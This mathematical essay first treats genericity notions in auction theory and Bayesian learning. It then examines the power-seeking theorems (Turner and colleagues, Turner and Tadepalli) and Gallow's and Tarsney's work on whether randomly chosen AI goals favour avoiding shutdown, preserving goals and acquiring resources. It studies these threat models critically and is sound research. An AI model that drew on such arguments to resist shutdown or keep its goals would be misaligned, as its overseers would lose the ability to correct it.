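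The topological result also depends on how the distance between priors is measured. In a supplement to their paper, Chen and Xiong consider total variation, which counts two priors as close only if they give nearly the same probability to every event. Suppose a bidder's value is 1 or ½ with equal probability and the bidder's beliefs are the same in both cases. Mixing a tiny share of this example into any prior changes the prior only slightly in total variation, and the example keeps a positive probability under further small changes. The priors that contain the example therefore form an open and dense set, and none of them allows full extraction. In the weak topology, however, a small change can give the two types slightly different beliefs, which the seller can exploit with large bets.

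Other authors disputed the choice of space. Barelli (2009), in *On the genericity of full surplus extraction in mechanism design*, pointed out that Heifetz and Neeman's theorem isn't comparable with Crémer and McLean's, which didn't allow mixtures. He argued that full extraction is exceptional even without mixtures. Chen and Xiong (2011), in *The genericity of beliefs-determine-preferences models revisited*, found problems in his argument and proved that a revised version of the property is generic. Gizatulina and Hellwig vary the function that assigns beliefs to types, instead of the prior. A generic curve in three-dimensional space doesn't cross itself, because its strands have room to pass each other. Beliefs over infinitely many types have infinitely many dimensions, and a generic belief function satisfies even the stronger condition needed for extraction.

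Yet Gizatulina and Hellwig agree with Heifetz and Neeman that full extraction is unlikely in the real world. Their reason is that a seller would have to know exactly how buyers' beliefs depend on their types. This reason doesn't depend on how many priors or belief functions would allow extraction in principle.

Shyness relative to a convex set is also a weaker guide to likelihood than it may seem. Heifetz and Neeman consider all probability distributions on the real line and fix a number, such as ½. The distributions that give exactly ½ a probability of zero form a face, so they are shy, although they include the normal distribution and every other distribution with a density. In the weak topology they are residual, because giving ½ a probability below 1/n is an open and dense condition for each n. (Heifetz and Neeman state the reverse for the topological case. But the intersection they use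 describes distributions that give positive probability to every interval around the number, and a uniform distribution can do that without giving the number itself any.)

### Certainty of learning the truth

The philosophical dispute concerns *Bayesian* agents, who start with a probability for every hypothesis and revise it by conditioning on what they observe. Suppose such an agent sees an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and wants to know whether a hypothesis H about the whole sequence is true. A standard theorem implies that, before seeing any digits, the agent must be certain that its probability for H will tend to 1 if H is true and to 0 if H is false.

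Gordon Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" means pride), argued that this certainty is a defect in Bayesianism as an account of rationality. Suppose that after any finite string of digits, some continuation raises the agent's probability for H above ½ and another lowers it below ½. For each m, the sequences on which the probability exceeds ½ at some time after step m form an open dense set, and so do those on which it falls below ½. The probability therefore crosses ½ infinitely often on a residual set of sequences. The agent is certain that this won't happen, although it is topologically typical.

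For example, suppose an agent gives probability ½ to the hypothesis H that the digits are eventually all 0, and otherwise expects fair coin tosses. If H is true, the agent expects the last 1 to be at position n with probability 2⁻ⁿ, with every choice of earlier digits equally likely. After the agent sees a 1 at position n followed by k zeros, the odds in favour of H are very nearly 2ᵏ⁻ⁿ⁺¹ to 1. If the tenth digit is a 1 and the next fifteen are zeros, the odds are 64 to 1 in favour. If the digit after those zeros is a 1, the odds fall to about 1 to 22 million.

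The agent's probability for H therefore reaches about ⅔ whenever a run of zeros grows as long as the part of the sequence before it. This happens infinitely often in every sequence in the residual set built from the intervals Uₙ in the first section, and a 1 follows each run. So the agent never settles on the truth for any sequence in that set. But a fair coin produces a sequence in the set with probability zero, and no sequence that satisfies H belongs to it, so the agent gives the set probability zero.

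Simon Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, replied that convergence should be understood in terms of large but finite numbers of observations, since nobody sees an infinite sequence. The agent in the example knows that it can still be misled after any finite number of observations. For instance, the probability that a fair coin gives zeros for all of the first ten digits is about one in a thousand.

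Adam Elga's *Bayesian Humility* (2016) focuses on another assumption of the convergence theorem, *countable additivity*. Under this rule, the probability that one of countably many mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Some Bayesians reject the rule, and they can allow an agent to doubt its own success. Suppose an agent gives probability ½ to a sequence being all zeros. It also believes that if the sequence contains a 1, the first is at a position drawn from a lottery over all whole numbers, in which each number has probability zero but some number is certain to be drawn. Any finite run of zeros rules out only positions with total probability zero, so the agent's probability for "all zeros" stays at ½ until a 1 appears. If the sequence is all zeros, that probability stays at ½ forever, so the agent gives probability ½ to its own failure.

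Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018) criticised the topological standard itself in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*. As the first section explained, the share of heads does not converge in a generic sequence of tosses. The strong law of large numbers leads us to expect convergence, but the sequences in which it happens form a meagre set. An agent that gave every residual set probability one would be certain, before the first toss, that the share of heads will never converge, and no finite run of tosses could change its mind. Even requiring only that residual sets have positive probability would exclude every countably additive agent that regards the order of the tosses as irrelevant, because such an agent is certain that the share converges.

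This is a strong objection to reading "residual" as "to be expected". But Belot's complaint doesn't depend entirely on that reading, because the agent's certainty comes from its own prior, which may be wrong. Someone certain that a coin is fair gives probability zero to the set of sequences in which 60 per cent of tosses are heads in the long run. If the coin actually has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads, such a sequence will occur with probability one.

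### Criteria for choosing

The choice depends partly on what the claim is for. Either notion is enough to show that a case exists, or that one exists close to any given case, because residual and prevalent sets are both dense in a complete space. A claim about robustness needs more, such as the open sets in the proof of Chen and Xiong's theorem, where one payment rule works for all nearby priors. A residual set need not contain any open set, so showing that a property is generic doesn't establish that it is robust.

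Hunt and colleagues recommend prevalence over the topological notions for claims about likelihood. The law of large numbers supports their rejection of category for this purpose, but the distributions with a density show that shy sets can contain ordinary cases. More generally, Stinchcombe proved that for any given distribution, some shy set has probability one. Neither category nor prevalence can replace knowledge of the process that generates the cases.

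A conclusion should also stay the same under changes in description that don't affect the question. A residual set remains residual under any continuous change of coordinates with a continuous inverse, which is useful if only nearness matters. Heifetz and Neeman's result depends instead on which priors are mixtures of which others, which is appropriate if mixing represents a seller's uncertainty. The topological result reverses under total variation, which is a more serious problem unless there is a reason to count priors as close when they only give similar probabilities to similar types.

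Finally, the problem may have a privileged measure. The physics of a fair coin determines one for sequences of tosses, which is a reason to disregard a residual set of probability zero. In Belot's dispute, the only available measure is the agent's own prior, whose reliability is in question. The economists had no accepted distribution over priors, and anyone who proposes a distribution over agents' goals has to justify that choice too.

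## What do the power-seeking theorems mean by "most reward functions"?

Turner and colleagues count reward functions within each orbit, the set of functions produced by permuting one function's rewards among the states. They therefore do not commit to any one distribution over agents' goals.

The power-seeking theorems are an attempt to make Nick Bostrom's *instrumental convergence* thesis (2012) precise. The thesis is that some intermediate aims, such as survival or resources, would help with so many final goals that a broad range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. The agents in the theorems have no instincts, which addresses critics' suspicion that this worry comes from imagining machines as people. Each agent follows an optimal policy for its reward function, and the theorems describe what those policies tend to have in common when the environment stays fixed and the reward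 function varies.

### Four outcomes

Suppose we add shutdown, a fourth inescapable end state, to the first section's example with end states A, B and C. The agent still does best by going to the state with the highest reward, including when it maximises its average reward.

Let the four rewards be 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. There are 24 possible orders. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of them, because the other three numbers can go to A, B and C in six ways. In the remaining 18, the agent does better by going to A, B or C. (The starting state has a reward too, but the agent collects it whatever it does. If we include a fifth number for it, shutdown is best in 30 of 120 permutations, which is the same share.)

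Every reward function with four different rewards gives the same split. Its orbit has 24 members, six of which favour shutdown. We therefore don't need to know how common each orbit is.

### Options as lists of visits

In larger environments, an agent's choice is rarely as simple as picking one state. It may pass through several states, alternate between two of them, or face random transitions. Turner and colleagues therefore describe each option by how often the agent visits each state. For a policy π that starts in state s, the *visit distribution* is

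f(γ) = e₀ + γe₁ + γ²e₂ + …,

where eₜ lists the probability of being in each state after t steps. If γ = 0.9 and the agent goes straight to A in the example above, the starting state gets the entry 1, A gets 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, and the other states get 0. Multiplying each entry by that state's reward and adding up the results gives the policy's value, which here is the starting state's reward plus nine times A's.

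The set of all visit distributions available from s represents the agent's options there. For a reward function R, the optimal value V*_R(s, γ) is the highest value that any of these distributions achieves.

The paper's main example has eight states. From the start, the agent can go left, go right or enter a terminal state that it can never leave. Going left takes it through a connecting state to either L₁ or L₂. It can stay in L₁ indefinitely or move to L₂, but from L₂ it must return to L₁. Going right takes it through another connecting state to R₁ or R₂. It can stay in either of these or move between them.

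Turner and colleagues call an option *dominated* if it is never the only best one. They can ignore dominated options because removing them never lowers the optimal value. Alternating between R₁ and R₂ is dominated because the agent does better by staying in whichever state has the higher reward, and if the rewards are equal, it makes no difference. Alternating between L₁ and L₂ isn't dominated, because if L₂ has a high reward, visiting it every other step is the best the agent can do on the left.

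### POWER

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it, they average the optimal value over a distribution D of reward functions:

POWER_D(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E is the average over reward functions R drawn from D. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects that reward just by being in s, whatever it does next. The later rewards have a total weight of γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front converts their sum into an average reward per step. The rewards have to be bounded so that the average exists.

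If D draws each state's reward independently and uniformly from the numbers between 0 and 1, three of the states have the following POWER:

| State | POWER | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal state | ½ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| L₁ | (⅔ + ½γ)/(1 + γ) | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| R₁ | ⅔ | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In the terminal state, the agent gets the same random reward forever, which averages ½. From R₁ it can settle in the better of two states, and the larger of two uniform draws averages ⅔. From L₁ it can also reach the better of two states on the next step. But on the step after that it is always in L₁, either because it stayed there or because it had to return from L₂. Its rewards therefore alternate between averages of ⅔ and ½, and the formula weights earlier rewards more heavily.

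An action *seeks more POWER* than another if the states it leads to have at least as much POWER on average. Moves that the agent can easily undo change POWER little when γ is close to 1. If the agent can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ.

The ranking in the table depends on D. If D always gives the terminal state a reward of 1 and every other state 0, the terminal state has a POWER of 1, while L₁ and R₁ have none. Turner and colleagues need a notion of "most" that applies to distributions too, to say that R₁ offers more power than the terminal state without relying on one distribution.

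### A vote within every orbit

We can permute a distribution over reward functions just as we permute a single reward function, by changing which state gets which rewards. The orbit of a distribution is the set of all distributions obtained this way. This definition also covers a single reward function, which we treat as the distribution that gives it probability one.

Let f₁ and f₂ be two quantities that depend on the distribution, such as the POWER of two states or the probabilities that two actions are optimal. Turner and colleagues write f₁ ≥_most f₂ if, for every distribution D under consideration,

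#{D′ in the orbit of D : f₁(D′) > f₂(D′)} ≥ #{D′ in the orbit of D : f₁(D′) < f₂(D′)},

where # stands for the number of members. They compare this to a vote. Each member of the orbit votes for whichever quantity is larger and abstains if they are equal, and f₁ must not lose the vote in any orbit.

This requirement is strong in that it does not allow even a null set of exceptional orbits. But it is weaker than the word "most" suggests, because a tie satisfies it. If all four states in the example have the same reward, the orbit has one member, every choice is optimal, and the tally is 0 to 0. If two states have reward 1 and two have reward 0, the orbit has six members. Three of them give shutdown a reward of 0, so only other states are optimal. The other three give the top reward to shutdown and one other state, so they count for neither side.

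Turner and colleagues add conditions under which the reverse relation, ≤_most, fails, which rules out the case where every orbit is tied. Formally, this means only that f₁ wins outright in at least one orbit. Their proofs show that f₁ does so whenever D draws each state's reward independently from the same bounded, continuous distribution.

### Why the larger set can't lose

The proof pairs each reward function that favours the smaller set of options with one that favours the larger set. In the four-outcome example, if shutdown has the highest reward, swapping the rewards of shutdown and A gives A the highest reward.

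In general, let φ be a permutation that swaps some disjoint pairs of states and leaves the rest alone. A set of options contains a *copy* of another set if some such φ turns every option in the second set into an option in the first. In the eight-state example, swapping L₁ with R₁ and L₂ with R₂ turns everything the agent can do from L₁ into something it can do from R₁. The reverse fails because the agent can settle in R₂ but not in L₂.

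Let a(R) be the value of the best option in the smaller set under the reward function R, and let b(R) be the value of the best option in the larger set. Write φR for the reward function after the swap. If R favours the smaller set, so that a(R) > b(R), then

b(φR) ≥ a(R) > b(R) ≥ a(φR).

The first inequality holds because the larger set contains a copy of every option in the smaller one, and after the swap each copy is worth what its original was worth before. The last one holds because the swap also makes each original worth what its copy was worth before, and the copies are all in the larger set. So φR favours the larger set.

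Two different reward functions remain different after the same swap, so each one that favours the smaller set has its own partner that favours the larger set. At least as many members of the orbit therefore favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. The same argument works for distributions if we replace the values a and b with averages.

Whether an option is optimal also depends on any options outside the two sets. The swap must therefore leave those other options unchanged as a group, or it could make one of them better than both sets. Several of the theorems' conditions serve this purpose.

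### Results for every discount rate

By Proposition 6.6, a state s has at least as much POWER as a state s′ for most bounded distributions, at every γ from 0 to 1, if the options from s contain a copy of the non-dominated options from s′. If s also has a non-dominated option outside the copy, the reverse relation fails for γ strictly between 0 and 1. In the eight-state example, R₁ therefore has more POWER than L₁ for most bounded distributions, and L₁ has more than the terminal state.

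Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, in a state s. Suppose the options that begin with a contain a copy of those that begin with a′. Then, at every γ from 0 to 1:

- if the agent can't return to s after taking a′, then a seeks at least as much POWER as a′ for most bounded distributions;
- if a, a′ and actions equivalent to them are the only ways to get from s to the states beyond them, then a is at least as likely to be optimal as a′ for most distributions.

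As before, the reverse relations fail for γ strictly between 0 and 1 if a leads to a non-dominated option outside the copy. In the eight-state example, going right beats going left in both respects. Turner and colleagues also suggest that a robot crossing a room containing a vase will tend not to break it immediately, because an unbroken vase leaves more options open.

The copies these propositions require are hard to find, as a small change to the four-outcome example shows. In the changed version, the agent first chooses between shutting down and staying on. If it stays on, it spends one step in a waiting state W and then chooses A, B or C. With uniform random rewards, W has a POWER of ¾, the average of the largest of three draws, while the shutdown state has a POWER of ½. But the options that begin with staying on contain no copy of shutting down, because they all pass through W first.

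The conclusion, and not only the proof, can then fail. With γ = ½, shutting down is worth the shutdown state's reward, and staying on is worth the average of W's reward and the best reward among A, B and C. Let the five rewards be −1, −10, −100, −1,000 and −10,000 in some order. The average of any two is close to half the worse one, so shutting down is better unless W's reward and the best reward among A, B and C are both higher than the shutdown state's. Shutting down is the best choice in 66 of the 120 permutations.

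### Results for average reward

A single step in W makes no difference to an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so with the same five numbers, shutdown is best for that agent in only 30 of the 120 permutations. Turner and colleagues' most widely applicable results are for this case, γ = 1.

These results concern *recurrent state distributions*, which list the share of time that the agent spends in each state in the long run. Alternating between L₁ and L₂ gives a half to each, for example, however the agent got there. *Theorem 6.13* compares two sets of these distributions, D and D′, that are available from the same state. It requires that

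- D contains a copy of D′;
- no state that appears in D or D′ also appears in any other non-dominated recurrent distribution.

For most distributions over reward functions, D is then at least as likely as D′ to contain an optimal long-run behaviour. The reverse does not hold if D also contains a non-dominated behaviour outside the copy. If a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, the theorem implies that, for most distributions, ending up in one of the first two is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in the third.

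*Corollary 6.14* applies this to a *1-cycle*, a state in which the agent can choose to remain forever. If the agent can reach at least two 1-cycles with certainty, then for most distributions, some long-run behaviour other than staying in a given one of them is at least as likely to be optimal as staying there. If it can reach a third, the reverse does not hold: it is not the case that, for most distributions, staying is at least as likely to be optimal as the alternatives. The corollary covers the four-outcome example, which has four 1-cycles. Proposition 6.9 is less useful there because it compares two actions, and comparing shutdown with A alone gives a tie.

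The corollary concerns where an agent ends up, so it doesn't imply that the agent avoids passing through a 1-cycle on the way. For example, a robot may stop briefly in the middle of a room and then move on. But an agent can't leave a terminal state, so if shutdown is terminal and the agent could reach other 1-cycles instead, optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown altogether.

Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, keeping its rules but replacing its score with an arbitrary reward function. They consider a position in which the player will be killed by a ghost if the player moves left. Death leads to one "game over" state, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run behaviours. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive for now, even though few resemble the game's original score.

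The paper shows with a counterexample that optimal policies do not seek POWER by definition. With uniform random rewards and γ = 1, one action leads to a state with a POWER of ¾ and another to a state with a POWER of ⅔, but the first action is optimal with probability ⅓ and the second with probability ⅔. POWER depends on how much reward an agent can get on average, so an action that leads to more POWER can still be suboptimal for most reward functions.

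The results for average reward also don't carry over to any fixed γ below 1. For each reward function, the optimal policies stop changing once γ is close enough to 1, but how close depends on the function. Turner and colleagues leave the connection between the two cases for future work, and only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources when γ is close to 1.

### From counting to probability

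A count of permutations becomes a probability only when the permutations are given weights. The footnote mentioned in the first section, about permutations that people may be more likely to specify, calls the equal weights within an orbit the *counting measure* and points to the paper's discussion section.

In that section, Turner and colleagues make two arguments about the weights. They first argue that, without prior information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking wherever the theorems apply. They then acknowledge that we do have prior information, because "AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function", but argue that it may still be hard to specify a permutation that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

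No theorem in the paper supports that reply. In the four-outcome example, a designer who wants the agent to shut down needs one of the six permutations that give shutdown the highest reward. If the designer can identify them, the other 18 don't matter. The count becomes relevant if designers can't tell what their reward function will make optimal, but whether they can tell is a question about people and engineering.

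The counts imply a result about probability under a symmetry assumption. Suppose a distribution D over reward functions stays the same however we permute the states. Its orbit then contains only D. Since the distributions in an orbit that favor the smaller set of options can't outnumber those that favor the larger set, D can't favor the smaller set. The larger set is therefore at least as likely as the smaller one to contain an optimal option when the reward function is drawn from D.

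If ties have probability zero, such a distribution makes all 24 orders of the four outcomes' rewards equally likely, so shutdown is best with probability ¼. Drawing the rewards independently from a single distribution gives this symmetry, but independence isn't necessary. We could also shuffle a fixed list of rewards, or add the same random amount to each of four independent draws from a single distribution.

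The theorems hold "for most distributions", which may not include the one we believe in. If we are certain that shutdown has the highest reward, the agent shuts down with probability one under our distribution. The theorem is still true, because it also covers the permuted distributions, and three quarters of those put the highest reward somewhere else. To conclude that the agent will probably avoid shutdown, we need a reason to treat the states alike. Goals that are random in a less symmetric way require a separate calculation.

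### Agents that don't maximise

Trained systems rarely follow optimal policies, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the swap argument doesn't depend on maximisation. They consider any decision rule with an adjustable parameter, such as a utility function that gives each outcome a number. The rule is *retargetable* from a small set of outcomes to a large one if some permutation turns every parameter that favours the small set into one that favours the large set. The swap argument then applies as before.

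They also obtained a stronger bound by using several permutations at once. A single swap shows only that at least as many reward functions favour the larger set as the smaller one. But in the four-outcome example, we can swap shutdown with A, B or C. Take the reward function that gives 4 to shutdown, 3 to A, 2 to B and 1 to C. The three swaps give the highest reward to A, B and C respectively. No reward function can result from two different swaps, because the outcome with the highest reward shows which swap we made. So the six permutations that favour shutdown have 18 distinct partners.

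In general, suppose n permutations each turn any reward function that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger set, and their results never coincide. Then in every orbit, at least n times as many members favour the larger set as favour the smaller one, so the larger set is at least as good for at least n/(n + 1) of the members. This bound is a half when n = 1 and three quarters with the three swaps. "At least as good" includes ties. If two states have reward 1 and two have reward 0, only half of the permutations strictly favour A, B or C, but the other half are ties, so the bound still holds.

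Counting directly gives the same answer for four outcomes but is impractical in larger environments. Turner and colleagues had asked whether a million suitable permutations would imply a stronger tendency than one. Turner and Tadepalli answered that they would, provided the permutations don't interfere with one another.

The result covers every rule that chooses outcomes based only on their expected utilities. One such rule, *satisficing*, picks at random among the outcomes whose utility reaches some threshold. Another, *Boltzmann rationality*, chooses each outcome with probability proportional to e^(utility/T) for some temperature T. The table applies several rules to the four outcomes with utilities 1, 2, 3 and 4. A permutation favours shutdown if the agent is more likely to choose shutdown than to choose any of the other three.

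| Decision rule | Permutations favouring shutdown | Ties | Permutations favouring A, B or C | Average chance of shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest utility | 6 | 0 | 18 | ¼ |
| Lowest utility | 6 | 0 | 18 | ¼ |
| Boltzmann, T = 1 | 6 | 0 | 18 | ¼ |
| Satisficing, threshold 3 | 0 | 12 | 12 | ¼ |
| Better of two random draws | 0 | 0 | 24 | ¼ |
| Uniformly random outcome | 0 | 0 | 24 | ¼ |
| Always shutdown | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

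With a threshold of 3, the satisficer accepts two outcomes. If shutdown is one of them, the agent chooses it half the time, which is a tie. If it isn't, the agent never shuts down. A less ambitious agent therefore has the same tendency to avoid shutdown, as does one that tries to minimize utility.

The last column shows why. Over all 24 permutations, each outcome gets each utility equally often, so any rule that treats the outcomes alike chooses each of them a quarter of the time on average. The tendency comes from having three outcomes on one side and one on the other. The rule that always shuts down is an exception because it chooses the same outcome regardless of the utilities.

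### What the agent can reach and what we permute

Choosing a random outcome is different from acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare the first to driving to a randomly chosen destination and the second to turning the steering wheel at random. A Pac-Man player that moves at random may soon die, although most outcomes in the game require it to survive. The theorems about outcomes therefore apply only to an agent competent enough to bring those outcomes about.

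Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player collects items while avoiding deadly traps. They consider training an agent by rewarding it for the items it holds at the end. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room, whatever the reward for each item. Changing the rewards can't get it out of that room, so it isn't retargetable in this sense.

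A better algorithm might learn to explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. If each item has a different positive value, the agent stays in the first room only if the key there is worth more than the sword. In that case, swapping the two values makes it leave. An idealised agent could bring about any screen reachable within 1,000 steps and would pick the one with the highest reward. For this agent, n is the number of those screens that require leaving the first room divided by the number that don't, rounded down. Turner and Tadepalli argue that this ratio is very large.

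They speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, so trained agents will tend to seek power once these methods are good enough. The argument is plausible for methods that can make an agent pursue whatever outcome we reward. But it also depends on changes in the reward producing corresponding changes in what the trained agent pursues, and the theorems don't address whether training does this.

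The result of a vote also depends on what we permute. The player in *Montezuma's Revenge* starts with five possible actions. Suppose climbing down the ladder is the only one that doesn't lead to death. If we assign five different rewards to these first actions, each action is best in a fifth of the permutations, so four fifths of the permutations favour a fatal action. If we assign rewards to final outcomes instead, and most of those outcomes require the player to be alive, most permutations favour climbing down. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents less worrying, but also less useful, if we can retarget them only between actions rather than between outcomes.

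## What changes when goals are drawn at random in other ways?

To turn the orbit theorems' counts into a probability that an agent avoids shutdown, we need a probability distribution over its goals. The philosophers J. Dmitri Gallow and Christian Tarsney have each proposed conditions this distribution should meet if we know nothing about what the agent wants. Another approach gives simple goals more weight than complicated ones.

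### Desires with a common average

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), imagines a superintelligent agent with unknown desires. A function D represents those desires by giving a number to every *world*, meaning every way that things could turn out. An act A leads to each world W with some probability P_A(W), and the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility,

Σ D(W) P_A(W),

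where the sum runs over all worlds. Since we don't know D, we treat its values as random. Gallow calls desires "sampled randomly" if they meet three conditions:

- D(W) has the same average, μ, for every world;
- D(W) is as likely to exceed μ by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount;
- the values of some worlds carry no information about the values of others.

These conditions imply a symmetry around the mean μ. If we replace every D(W) by 2μ − D(W), a world 3 points above average becomes one 3 points below it, and the new desires are exactly as probable as the original ones. The replacement reverses the agent's preference between any two acts, so for any two acts with different expected consequences, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. The conditions don't make all permutations equally likely, because D(W) can vary more widely for one world than for another.

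The same is true of *contingency plans*, which specify what the agent will do in every situation it might reach. A plan also leads to each world with some probability, so the reflection reverses preferences between plans. For example, the agent is as likely to prefer a plan to switch itself off at once as a plan to gather resources for a century. A plan is best only if it beats every rival, and it beats any given rival with probability ½, so no plan can be best with probability above ½.

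Gallow also proves a lower limit for *grand world* decisions, where a world includes the agent's own choice, so two acts never lead to the same world. If there are n acts, each has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being the best. In the previous section's example, where an agent chooses among shutdown, A, B and C, shutdown is therefore best with a probability between ⅛ and ½. The probability is close to ½ if the value of shutdown varies far more widely than the other three values, and close to ⅛ if it varies far less.

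### Three biases

For more definite results, Gallow assumes that all the values D(W) are independent draws from the same normal distribution. The standard deviation of an act's expected utility is then proportional to

√(Σ P_A(W)²).

This quantity is 1 for an act that leads to one world with certainty, and ½ for an act that leads to four worlds with equal probability. When there are at least three acts, an act whose expected utility has a wider spread is more likely to be the best (and also more likely to be the worst). Suppose that one act leads to a single world with certainty and two others each lead to four equally likely worlds of their own. The first act is best with a probability of about 40 per cent, and each of the others with about 30 per cent. The agent is therefore biased towards acts with less uncertain outcomes.

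The agent is also biased towards acts that keep its options open. In one of Gallow's examples, it is offered a different prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait. With ten prizes there are ten plans, each equally likely to be the best, and nine of them begin with waiting. The agent therefore waits on the first day with 90 per cent probability, even though it is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. The same probability holds for what Gallow calls a *resolute* agent, which picks the best plan at the outset and sticks to it, and for a *sophisticated* agent, which first works out what it would choose later and so compares the first prize with the best of the other nine.

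The third bias is towards preserving desires. Suppose the agent can keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or change them in a way that will make it choose a. It could bring about three worlds: keeping its desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, and changing them and getting a. If the values of these worlds are independent draws from one distribution, then with probability ⅔ the best world is one where the agent keeps its desires. This is again because keeping them leaves two possibilities open, while changing them leaves one.

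A bias towards keeping options open can favour dangerous acts. Gallow considers an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1-in-6 chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Suppose it can play at most two rounds, and all five possible endings have independent, normally distributed values. Playing is then the better first move with a probability of about 64 per cent, because it begins two of the three plans. (Death counts as one more world here, which the agent might like or dislike.)

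### Why this supports less than Bostrom claimed

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom listed self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources as means to a wide range of ends. He used the list to argue that "the default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe" (quoted in Gallow).

Gallow finds general support only for goal preservation. Cognitive enhancement may even leave more to chance, because an agent can't easily predict what it will choose once it is more intelligent. A bias towards more choices doesn't clearly favour eliminating humans either, since other decision-makers tend to present an agent with more choices. An act can also be more likely than its alternatives without being likely. If people prefer round numbers, someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than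 456,034, but is still unlikely to say either.

He also objects to inferring that an agent will pursue something because having it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he doesn't try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Replying that a superintelligence could become rich without giving up much assumes something about its desires, because what counts as giving something up depends on what the agent wants.

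Bostrom's argument requires that acquiring vast resources would "promote" almost any goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that neither of the two main philosophical accounts of promotion supports this. His objection doesn't depend on how we distribute probability over goals.

Gallow's conclusion is well supported as a claim about what holds in every decision. It is less reassuring about particular decisions, because the bias is very strong in the example with ten prizes.

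### A dispute over the distribution

When Gallow posted a draft for comment, one reader objected that his examples contained nothing like acquiring technology or resources. The reader proposed a model with a million time steps in which 1,000 numbers describe the state of the world. The utility function would be drawn at random from a *Gaussian process*, a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. Resources and technology would give the agent more control over the 1,000 numbers, so the reader expected that acquiring them early would be worthwhile under most utility functions drawn this way.

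Gallow replied that this model has two opposing biases. More plans begin with gaining power, but those plans also leave more to chance. He had "no idea" which bias would be stronger.

If the Gaussian process has a constant average, reflecting every value about that average leaves the distribution unchanged, so any two complete plans are still equally likely to beat each other. This doesn't refute the reader, because the odds for the first step can still be uneven, as they are with the ten prizes.

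The four-outcome example shows how the two biases interact. If all the outcomes are certain, shutdown is best with probability ¼. If A, B and C are gambles, each with four equally likely results of its own, the probability rises to about 0.35. Making the gambles less predictable can bring it closer to ½ but never above, because shutdown beats any one of them only half the time. Unpredictability can weaken the bias against a single certain option, but can't reverse it. The bias can reverse when there are two certain options and three gambles. If the gambles are so unpredictable that their expected utilities are all close to μ, one of the certain options is best with a probability of nearly ¾.

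Another reader thought that worlds with features in common shouldn't have independent values. The result about pairs of plans doesn't need independence, because it requires only that reversing all the desires at once leaves their joint distribution unchanged. But the bias towards keeping options open may not hold without independence. If the agent cared only about whether it was running, A, B and C would always have the same value, and shutdown would be best half the time. Gallow calls his way of spreading probability over desires very natural, but whether independence is natural depends on how much the agent's possible goals have in common.

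### Symmetry without independence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops independence altogether. He considers a finite set of at least three outcomes with utilities between 0 and 1, and he calls a utility function "randomly generated" if its distribution is:

- *symmetric*, so that permuting the utilities among the outcomes doesn't change their probability;
- *regular*, so that every set of utility functions with positive volume has positive probability;
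- *almost surely non-uniform*, so that the agent has probability zero of valuing all outcomes equally.

Symmetry represents ignorance about which outcomes the agent likes best. Regularity prevents us from ruling out any region of possible goals, and the third condition excludes agents with no preferences. Tarsney accepts a conclusion only if it holds for every distribution that meets all three conditions.

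The agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches an outcome. At each position, its possible strategies give it a set of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney measures power by comparing these sets. A ranking of positions is *weakly convergent* if an agent choosing between two positions is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one as the lower-ranked one. It is *strictly convergent* if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and *absolutely convergent* if it does so with probability one.

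**Inclusion.** One position has more power than another in this sense if it offers all the other's lotteries and at least one more. Proposition 1 states that this ranking is strictly but not absolutely convergent. No agent does worse with the larger set. Because the smaller set is closed and convex, a flat boundary separates it from any extra lottery. Under some utility function, the extra lottery is therefore better than everything in the smaller set, and the same is true for all utility functions close enough to that one. By regularity, such functions have positive probability. When the larger set offers nothing better, the agent is indifferent and chooses at random.

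For example, suppose one position lets the agent secure outcome 1 or 2, and another lets it secure 1, 2 or 3. If ties have probability zero, outcome 3 is best with probability ⅓, and the agent then chooses the second position. Otherwise it is indifferent and picks either position with equal probability, so it chooses the second with probability ⅔ overall.

**Interiority** is a stricter relation that requires the smaller set to lie entirely inside the larger one, without touching its boundary. By Proposition 2, it is absolutely convergent. The agent can take the best lottery in the smaller set, move a tiny amount of probability from a worse outcome to a better one, and still have a lottery from the larger set, so the larger set is strictly better unless all outcomes have the same utility.

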